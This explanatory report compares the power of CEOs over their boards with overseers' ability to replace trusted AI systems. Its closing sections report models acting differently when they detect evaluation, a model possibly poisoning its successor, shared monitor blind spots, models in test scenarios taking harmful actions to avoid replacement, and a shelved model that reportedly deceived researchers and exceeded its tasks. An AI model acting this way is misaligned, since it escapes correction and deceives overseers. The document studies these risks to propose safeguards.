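Bertrand and Mullainathan found that companies with a large shareholder on the board paid their CEOs less for luck. This is harder for the market account to explain, because competition from rivals should raise pay at all oil companies, whoever sits on their boards. Jenter and Kanaan's finding that CEOs lose their jobs after industry slumps complicates the power account too, since a CEO who fully controlled the board would not only earn more in good times but also keep the job in bad ones.

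### Seventy years of pay

Frydman and Saks collected data on top executives' pay at large US companies back to 1936. Pay fell in the 1940s and then grew slowly until the mid-1970s, even though companies grew a great deal in the 1950s and 1960s. The close link between pay and company size that Gabaix and Landier found therefore holds only in recent decades. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007), which defends Gabaix and Landier's work, accepts that social constraints held pay down in the earlier period but argues that their theory is compatible with such constraints.

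The same history is hard to explain with the managerial-power account. Boards were less independent in the 1950s than in the 1990s, so CEOs should have found it easier to overpay themselves in the 1950s. Supporters of the account can reply that outrage limited pay more then. But if unmeasured changes in social attitudes can explain any period that doesn't fit, the history can't be used to tell which account is right.

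### Few CEOs move between companies

The argument that competition sets CEO pay relies on companies bidding against each other for CEOs. In *The Market for CEOs*, Cziraki and Jenter found that large US companies very rarely hire this way. More than 80% of new CEOs were current or former employees or directors of the company, and only about 3% were sitting CEOs hired away from another company.

Rival offers could still set pay even if few CEOs change companies, because a board can match an offer to keep its CEO. Chollete and Merkurieva (2022) built a model that includes such counter-offers, the difficulty of finding candidates, and the cost of replacing a CEO. They estimate that headhunting explains about 25% of the growth in executive pay, and they attribute most of the growth to sitting CEOs getting a larger share of the value created by their match with the company.

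That result is closer to Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model than to either of the main accounts. In their model, a CEO can have bargaining power without a rival offer.

### Who gains from good and bad news

Taylor (2013), in *CEO Wage Dynamics*, measured how CEOs and shareholders divide the gains and losses that arise as boards learn about their CEOs, by following changes in pay. Suppose that after a year of high profits, everyone raises their estimate of what the CEO will add to next year's profit by $10 million. If the CEO gets a $5 million raise, the CEO and the shareholders each get half of the gain.

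Nobody can observe these expectations, so Taylor infers them from share prices and pay. A large raise after good returns could mean that the CEO has a lot of bargaining power, or that investors learned a lot about the CEO from the returns. *CEO Wage Dynamics* (Taylor 2010), a draft of the study, explains how share-price volatility helps to tell these apart. Volatility should fall during a CEO's tenure as investors learn how able the CEO is. It should fall more if there was more to learn, but less if the CEO's pay absorbs much of the gain.

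Taylor's published estimates show CEOs capturing about half of the gain from good news about their ability and bearing none of the loss from bad news. He concludes that CEOs and shareholders have roughly equal bargaining power. An earlier draft put the CEO's share at 20% to 32% for good news and 8% to 20% for bad news, so the estimates depend heavily on the method. Gabaix and Landier's model implies a CEO share of 2%, while Nguyen and Nielsen's study of sudden deaths estimates it at 65%.

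CEO pay that rises but never falls may be a form of insurance as well as a sign of power. CEOs who dislike risk will accept lower pay if the company promises not to cut it, and a company can bear that risk more easily than one person can. Taylor found that pay was just as protected at companies with high institutional ownership, where shareholders should be better able to resist a powerful CEO. He also calculated that a company would have to offer a very cautious CEO nearly 12 times as much in the first year to keep the freedom to cut pay. The insurance could therefore be worth a lot, but the estimate depends on how cautious CEOs are assumed to be.

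Protected pay also affects dismissal. If bad news later cancels the $10 million gain in the example, the CEO keeps the $5 million raise and now costs $5 million a year more than an equally able successor. Replacing the CEO would save $25 million in pay over five more years, but if the change costs $50 million, the board will rationally keep the CEO and go on overpaying.

### Tesla's 2018 award

In January 2018, the board of the electric-car maker Tesla granted its CEO, Elon Musk, the largest pay award in the history of public companies. It offered him options to buy 12% of the company's shares, split into 12 equal parts. He would earn each part only if Tesla added another $50 billion in market value, starting from about $50 billion, and met a target for revenue or profit. The award would be worth up to $55.8 billion if Tesla met all the targets.

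A shareholder sued, and Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for him in January 2024. McCormick (2024), in *Tornetta v. Musk*, described a board with close ties to the man it was paying:

- Antonio Gracias, a member of the pay committee, had invested in Musk's companies for about two decades, made more than $1 billion from them and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family.
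- Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the committee, had known Musk for over 15 years and had invested tens of millions of dollars in his companies.
- James Murdoch was a friend whom Musk and others recruited to the board after a family holiday together.
- Robyn Denholm had no personal tie to Musk, but earned most of her wealth as a Tesla director and later sold some of her options for $280 million.

Tesla's top lawyer, who ran much of the process, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Musk proposed the basic terms in a phone call with Ehrenpreis in April 2017, and the committee considered no serious alternative until Musk reduced his request six months later. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." The committee did not compare the award with pay at other companies. One adviser calculated that it was 250 times the median for similar companies.

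McCormick also found signs of the concealment that Bebchuk and Fried's theory predicts. Drafts of the proxy statement described the April phone call, but the final version sent to shareholders before their vote left it out and called every committee member independent. The committee required Musk to hold his shares for five years partly because this lowered the value Tesla had to report for the award.

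Tesla's directors said they needed the award to keep Musk, but McCormick found that he had not threatened to leave. Musk had said in May 2017 that he would not be CEO forever, then made clear that he meant to stay involved with Tesla for life. He testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award. He already owned 21.9% of the company, and if Tesla grew from $50 billion to $650 billion, those shares alone could gain about $131 billion in value. The board never asked whether he needed a further $55.8 billion to stay and work hard.

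McCormick explained the directors' behaviour partly through the idea of a "Superstar CEO", someone who directors and investors believe makes a unique contribution to a company's value. Directors who believe this hesitate to question the CEO, whether or not they are right. Tesla had not identified any potential successor before 2021. Musk therefore had great bargaining power without threatening anyone.

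### The appeal

McCormick cancelled the award. In 2018, 73% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Musk and his brother had supported it, but she gave the result little weight because Tesla had misinformed those shareholders.

Tesla then asked its shareholders to vote on the pay plan again. A special committee that had shrunk to one director recommended approval, and Tesla sent shareholders the full text of McCormick's ruling. It also warned that a new pay plan could cause an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. In June 2024, a majority of the disinterested shares voted in favour. That December, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to change its judgment. McCormick held that a company could not overturn a verdict with a vote arranged after the trial, and that the new proxy statement was also misleading.

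The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award on 19 December 2025. *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) held that cancelling a contract is appropriate only if both sides can return to where they started. Musk had already met the targets, and the court could not give him back six years of work. The court also held that the gains on shares he already owned were not payment for that work. By then the award was worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

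On appeal, the justices decided only that cancelling Musk's pay package was the wrong remedy. They disagreed on whether he and the directors had breached their duties, so the appeal did not settle whether the board had bargained properly. The court awarded the shareholder $1 in damages and left open whether Musk had controlled Tesla (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*).

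### The 2025 award and the threat to leave

Tesla had meanwhile moved its legal home to Texas and, in September 2025, granted Musk a new award worth up to $1 trillion. Nasdaq's rules required a shareholder vote on the award, though Texas law did not, according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*.

This time, Tesla (2025) told shareholders that the "fundamental question" was whether they wanted to retain Musk. Invezz (2025) reports that his threat to leave if they voted no heavily influenced the debate. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.1% of Tesla, opposed the award because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and the company's dependence on one person. The advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis also recommended voting against it, as they had with the 2018 award.

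Shareholders approved the award on 6 November with about 77% of the vote. It would have passed without Musk's own shares, since Fortune (2026) puts support excluding them at over 70%. In a separate advisory vote on executive pay, support was 78.2% with insiders' shares and 69.2% without them, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025).

### Two readings of Tesla

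Supporters of the market account can point out that board capture cannot explain why shareholders with no tie to Musk approved his pay three times, once after receiving a court ruling that set out the board's failings. Tesla's value also rose more than tenfold under the 2018 award, and shareholders kept most of the gain.

But a vote like this shows only that shareholders preferred the award to the risk of losing the CEO. Suppose investors think a company is worth $1.4 trillion with its CEO and $1.1 trillion without. They will approve any award that costs them less than $300 billion, even if the CEO would have stayed for $50 billion. The board's job is to find out whether the CEO would accept less, and Tesla's board did not try in 2018. In 2025, nobody could test Musk's threat without risking his departure.

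Competition from other companies does not explain the size of the 2018 award either. In Gabaix and Landier's equation, pay rises with the cube root of the company's own size. For size alone to justify an award 250 times the median pay, Tesla would have to be about 16 million times as large as the median company. Spreading the award over its ten-year term reduces that multiple to about 16,000. The model describes typical pay, so one extreme case does not refute it, but something other than company size must explain this award.

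### What each account explains badly

The managerial-power account does not easily explain how CEO pay has changed over time. Pay rose sixfold while boards were becoming more independent, and it fell with share prices in the financial crisis, when captured boards should have protected it. The account also fits Tesla poorly, because outrage did not stop the company's awards even though they were highly visible and widely criticised.

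The market account does not easily explain differences in pay between companies of similar size. It does not predict that how much CEOs are rewarded for luck will depend on who sits on the board, or that pay will be higher where directors have social ties to the CEO or joined after the CEO took office. CEOs also rarely move between companies, so it is doubtful that rival offers directly set most CEOs' pay.

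A board's failure to prepare a successor can raise a CEO's pay and make the CEO hard to dismiss, but this gets little attention in either the power or the competition account.

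## When a departed CEO is quickly reinstated

A board with enough votes to remove its CEO may still be unable to make the removal last. At OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026, a successful CEO was back in charge within two weeks of leaving, after employees, investors or politicians pressed for his return. These cases show that people outside the boardroom can leave a board with no practical choice but to reinstate a CEO, though two cases can't show how often this happens. Some boards may never attempt a dismissal because they expect such a reaction, and there is no way to count them.

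### Who could remove OpenAI's CEO

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control (*China Entrepreneur* 中国企业家杂志, 2026). The directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Microsoft had invested $13 billion (Fortune, 2024), but investors had no vote on who sat on the board, which protected the directors from outsiders better than a staggered board or a poison pill could.

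In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: CEO Sam Altman, president and chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held no OpenAI shares, according to *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023).

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that removing him had not been feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

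### What the directors knew

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

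Toner later testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), and these doubts affected everything else the directors had to judge.

The evidence had weaknesses. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several witnesses named in the memo because it "didn't occur" to him. He had believed what Murati told him, and later concluded that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Secrecy kept Altman from organising resistance before the vote, but also made it hard for the directors to check the claims or win support among the staff.

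### Five days in November

- Thursday 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim CEO, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.
- Friday 17 November: Sutskever told Altman on a video call. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat.
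- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: The directors discussed Altman's return without reaching a deal. They also spoke briefly with a rival company, Anthropic, about a merger. On Sunday they replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Employees threatened in a letter to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, whose CEO, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. More than 700 of about 770 signed, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026). Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too.
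- Tuesday 21 November: The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats to Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Only D'Angelo remained of the four who had dismissed Altman.

### Why the threat to quit was credible

An employee who resigns alone in protest loses a salary without changing the board's decision. Nadella's offer removed most of that cost. The head of the software company Salesforce also promised to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). Each new signature made staying less attractive, since few people want to work at a company that everyone else is leaving.

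The signatures are an imperfect measure of loyalty to Altman. Some employees may have signed to protect the company, their shares in it or their standing with colleagues. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction.

A threat like this can outweigh a strong case for dismissal even if the staff will probably not carry it out. Suppose a new CEO would make a company worth 10% more if the staff stayed, but a mass exit would destroy 80% of its value. If *p* is the probability of that exit, the expected change in value is

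(1 − *p*) × 10% − *p* × 80%,

which is negative once *p* exceeds one in nine. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the staff had signed and each had another job waiting.

Structural models of dismissal treat the cost of replacing a CEO as fixed before the board decides, but at OpenAI, Altman's supporters raised that cost after the board fired him. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

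### Why the board yielded

In principle, a board with a mission could have let the company fail. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but later that morning she told a Microsoft executive that the directors were close to resigning.

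Microsoft's offer weakened the argument based on OpenAI's mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work could have continued under Altman and outside the nonprofit's control. The directors would probably have kept authority over OpenAI but lost influence over the technology they wanted to oversee.

The directors who had fired Altman had also run out of allies. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not step down, Fortune (2023) reports. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three held three of the four remaining seats, and nobody outvoted them.

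Murati's support might have changed the outcome. According to Toner, Murati was willing to serve as interim CEO only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling the staff that her concerns had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's silence resembles that of the doubting directors in Warther's model.

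Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring Altman back. Her account is good evidence of what senior staff feared, but she also has a reason to defend switching sides.

### What the reinstatement left unsettled

Altman returned as CEO without a board seat. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed his dismissal and found that a breakdown in trust between him and the earlier board had led to it. He rejoined the board in March 2024. Fortune described Taylor and Summers as more investor-friendly than the directors they replaced. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

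The outcome resembles the one in the bargaining model, but outsiders can't easily tell how friendly a board is to its CEO. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

Much of the testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its mission. The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was not about whether the board was right to fire Altman. Altman denied being dishonest and called the firing an "incredible betrayal", Quartz (2026) reports.

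The texts and signed documents establish the order of events fairly well. The directors' motives are less certain, because the witnesses disagree and have interests of their own. Sutskever testified that the other directors were more open than he was to the Anthropic merger, but Toner publicly disputed this, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

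### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as president, CEO and director of Nvidia, which designs chips for AI, on 12 November 2026. He had co-founded the company and led it for 33 years. Nvidia gave no reason for his departure. It made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim CEO and began looking for a permanent successor.

The resignation followed reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang does not believe she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

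On 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board said input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026) also cites his candour and support from the market as reasons. According to Holt (2026) in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*, the board had not originally intended to bring him back.

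Huang resigned, so his reinstatement did not reverse a dismissal, though outsiders cannot tell whether the directors pressed him to leave. Most reports describe a resignation, but a photo caption in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes him as "removed". Because Huang was 63, whether Parrino's method classifies his departure as forced could depend on which article a researcher read.

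The most visible pressure came from the White House. President Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before the vote, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). He afterwards claimed credit for the return, according to *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, 2026). Huang later disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice while Huang was out of office. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

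If the directors' main worry was national security, new information from the government was a good reason to change their minds. But the government also decides which chips Nvidia may export, so the directors had a reason to accept its assurances even if they privately doubted them. Either reason could explain a unanimous vote.

The scrutiny continued after Huang's return. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, he apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards and said he now believed that computers containing its chips were being smuggled. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, who may have to defend the reinstatement under oath.

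### A dismissal that lasted

Steve Easterbrook became CEO of McDonald's in 2015, and its share price roughly doubled over the next four years. In November 2019, the board dismissed him for violating company policy by having a consensual relationship with an employee, and he did not return.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 | McDonald's, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the CEO left | Dismissal | Resignation | Dismissal |
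| Stated reason | Lack of candour, without examples | None | Breach of a specific policy |
| Successor | Two interim CEOs in three days | Interim CEO | Permanent CEO at once |
| Main pressure for a return | Staff and Microsoft | US president and investors | No comparable campaign |
| Outcome | Board agreed to his return after four days | Returned after 11 days | Left for good |

McDonald's had a permanent successor ready in Chris Kempczinski, who ran its US business. The board could explain the dismissal briefly, and Easterbrook publicly agreed that he should go. He also had a financial reason to leave quietly, because the board treated the dismissal as without cause and let him keep shares and options worth tens of millions of dollars.

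McDonald's staff had less power to reverse their CEO's dismissal than OpenAI's staff did. McDonald's depended on its brand, property and contracts with franchisees, who ran more than 90% of its restaurants, so no competitor could have taken over the business by offering jobs to a few hundred people.

Easterbrook's dismissal lasted even though the McDonald's board did not have better evidence than OpenAI's. The company's first investigation missed relationships he had hidden with three other employees. McDonald's sued him in 2020 after discovering them, and he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million in a settlement the next year. OpenAI's directors had a much longer list of complaints, but they did not share it with the people whose support they needed.

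The cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. A board can prepare a permanent successor and a reason it is willing to give in public, though it cannot easily change how much its company depends on a few hundred specialists.

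## What this implies for replacing a trusted AI system

An organisation that relies on an AI system normally has the right to replace it, as a board has the right to dismiss its CEO. The system's overseers may be the developer that trained it or a customer that uses it. If success can weaken a board's ability to remove a CEO, it might also weaken overseers' ability to remove a trusted AI system. The argument has six steps:

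1. An AI system does well at the work its overseers can check.
2. Its good record leads them to check it less.
3. The same record leads them to give it more work, and staff, software and customers adapt to it.
4. Less checking makes it harder to discover that the system should go, and more dependence makes it costlier to remove.
5. None of this affects the overseers' right to replace the system.
6. They can therefore keep the right to replace it while losing the practical ability to do so.

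This conclusion holds even if the system does not seek power. The overseers would keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, but lose real authority, the effective control over decisions.

### Who has argued something similar

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between replacing a trusted AI system and dismissing a CEO, but several writers apply principal-agent theory to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economic theory and the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own.

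The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the theory supports alarm about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, until people gradually lose control of society. Hanson points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses for their employers. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers.

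Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that the economic models rarely cover an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that small changes in the models' assumptions can alter the results. They also thought that economists' usual measure of the problem, the extra earnings an agent can extract, was too narrow for the risks people fear from AI.

Hanson's objection only partly applies to the six-step argument, which depends on hidden information and on how hard the agent is to replace, not on the agent's intelligence. Hanson lists both factors among those that do make agency problems worse. His reasoning still suggests that the overseers of an AI system are safer with several able systems that can expose and replace one another, just as the young monarch is safer with several able advisers.

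*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument, but about societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, so people could lose influence as AI takes over that work, even without a sudden seizure of power. One of the mechanisms it describes also applies within a single organisation. A company that expects to automate a task has less reason to train people to do it, so the human alternative may disappear before the AI system has proved reliable.

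*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume AI will progress without interruption. A single organisation can depend on its current system even if progress is interrupted. If progress stopped, better successors would stop arriving.

### Less checking after a good record

The corporate evidence only partly supports the second step. In the bargaining model, routine checks lose value after a run of success, but Jenter and Lewellen found little sign that real boards stop reacting to new results.

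An AI system can justify a larger reduction in checks than a CEO can, because it can build a much longer record. Suppose overseers check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no serious errors. They can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1%, which is more than any board learns about its CEO. It would be sensible to check such tasks less often.

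But the estimate covers only that kind of task. If the system has been summarising invoices and now starts to approve payments, its 3,000 good summaries are weak evidence of how well it will approve them. A CEO has most of the job's powers from the first day, whereas an organisation can extend an AI system's powers in stages. After each extension, the existing record comes from a period when the system had fewer powers than it has now.

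A long record is also poor evidence if the system behaves well only when it detects a check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system is like this and a 95% chance that it always behaves well. It will pass every check in either case, so after a million passes the chance is still 5%. This possibility has some experimental support. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A CEO can also behave better in front of directors, but poor decisions usually show up in the company's results eventually.

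Competition may weaken oversight of AI systems more than oversight of CEOs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to rivals that give AI systems more control. Overseers might then stop making checks that are still worthwhile. Boards face no similar pressure, since a company gains little speed when its directors stop evaluating the CEO.

### AI systems that help to build their own overseers

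CEOs once sat on the committees that nominated the directors who oversaw them. An AI system could gain similar influence by writing the tests for its successor, scoring the answers or monitoring other copies of itself.

AI systems already do much of the work of developing new ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic to a British parliamentary committee, summarises the findings. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. This shows how much a model could influence its successors, but it is not evidence that any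 model has misused that influence.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that an AI model whose goals conflict with its developer's might try to "poison its successor". Apollo Research is now looking for such behaviour at OpenAI. In Geelen and Hajda's model, a CEO can similarly sabotage a potential replacement.

Shared blind spots could weaken oversight even without sabotage. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and the overseers add a second with the same miss rate. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if the second monitor comes from the same family of models and misses 60% of what the first one misses, 6% get past both.

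Overseers could adapt Coles and colleagues' measure of co-option by tracking the share of tests and monitors that the current system or a closely related one helped to build. They can also plant thousands of known harmful actions and count how many each monitor catches, while a board can't run a similar test on its directors. If overseers do this, a high share would be less worrying than high co-option on a board.

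### Outside evaluators and their terms

Evaluators from outside a developer could provide a more independent check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The following month, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first on-site assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

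METR, Transluce and Apollo Research work under different terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's publication terms.

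| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; information from staff discussions needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

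Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also had to approve the Transluce staff who would take part. It is reasonable for OpenAI to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company that approves its own examiners has some of the influence that CEOs had over board nominations.

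METR's work at Anthropic shows why publication terms matter as well as access. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a letter with the same title as METR's report, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would let someone outside the company examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

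The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Hwang and Kim's findings on directors suggest that such ties could matter even when no money changes hands. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still depends on companies for access.

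An evaluator is more like an auditor than a director, because it can report a problem but cannot vote to remove anything. In these arrangements the developer, not the AI system, is in the CEO's position, because it controls much of what the evaluators see and publish. Transluce's terms partly address this, since its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps only if the committee is willing to act on them.

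### Users who want the old system back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or thought of it as a companion. The next day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have it back.

The reversal resembles Altman's reinstatement in 2023, but GPT-4o's users had less leverage than OpenAI's staff because they could not take the model to another company. They could only complain or cancel their subscriptions.

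OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time it kept to its decision despite further protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day, though with hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users' attachment to the model therefore delayed its retirement by six months but did not prevent it. The delay gave users time to try newer models, which may have helped.

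The episode is weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch and had little to lose by restoring it. Users might protest less if a developer showed them that a model was dangerous, and the developer would have a stronger reason not to restore it.

An earlier problem with GPT-4o shows that users' approval can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that users in its trials had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. Popularity can protect a poorly performing CEO, but in this case the fault itself may have made the system more popular.

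### What replacement costs

Estimates of the cost of replacing a CEO are a poor guide to the cost of replacing an AI system. The overseers of an AI system can often copy it, try out a candidate in the same job for a month, and easily restore the old system if the new one fails, none of which a board can do with a CEO.

Developers can also make a mistaken retirement easier to reverse by keeping the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model). In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they have about future models. One reason for these commitments was that, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no acceptable alternative.

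Preserving an old model makes it less risky to try a new one. It also gives dissatisfied users something to campaign for, as happened with GPT-4o. Preserved weights are useful in an emergency only if someone has kept the hardware and software needed to run them.

The remaining costs involve the people and systems around the model. A customer may have to rewrite instructions, repeat safety tests and retrain staff. The manager who chose the system may also have to admit a mistake, a personal cost like those directors bear in Taylor's model. A supplier can gain bargaining power from these costs even if its system makes no demands. If switching would cost a customer $5 million, the supplier can raise its price by nearly that much before the customer gains by leaving.

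A new model is not automatically a safe replacement. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

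Running two models in parallel would expose differences like these, but not faults that both models share. If the same developer trained both on similar data with similar methods, they may agree only because they make the same mistakes. Comparing the old model with a successor from a different developer is a better test, although that developer may also have used similar data and methods.

### Grounds for optimism

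Developers replace AI models far more often than boards replace CEOs. Gangwar notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. Customers who change models several times a year get practice at switching.

Counts of emergency withdrawals could also understate overseers' control, just as counts of firings exclude the many CEOs who leave quietly after poor results. A developer worried about a model might retire it early and announce an upgrade.

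Most model changes are an easy test of overseers' control, because the new model is better and comes from the same supplier. Withdrawing a system they rely on when the alternative is less capable would be a harder test. OpenAI came closer to that when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which promised to be more capable. But no customers depended on Astra yet, so the decision was more like rejecting a candidate for CEO than dismissing a sitting one.

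### Safeguards

The corporate evidence suggests several precautions:

- **Review the system whenever its powers grow.** A good record can justify fewer routine checks on familiar tasks, but new powers should require new tests. Some of these should look like ordinary work, in case the system behaves differently when it detects a check.
- **Keep some tests and monitors that the system did not help to build.** Overseers should record what share of their checks this covers and measure each monitor's errors with planted examples.
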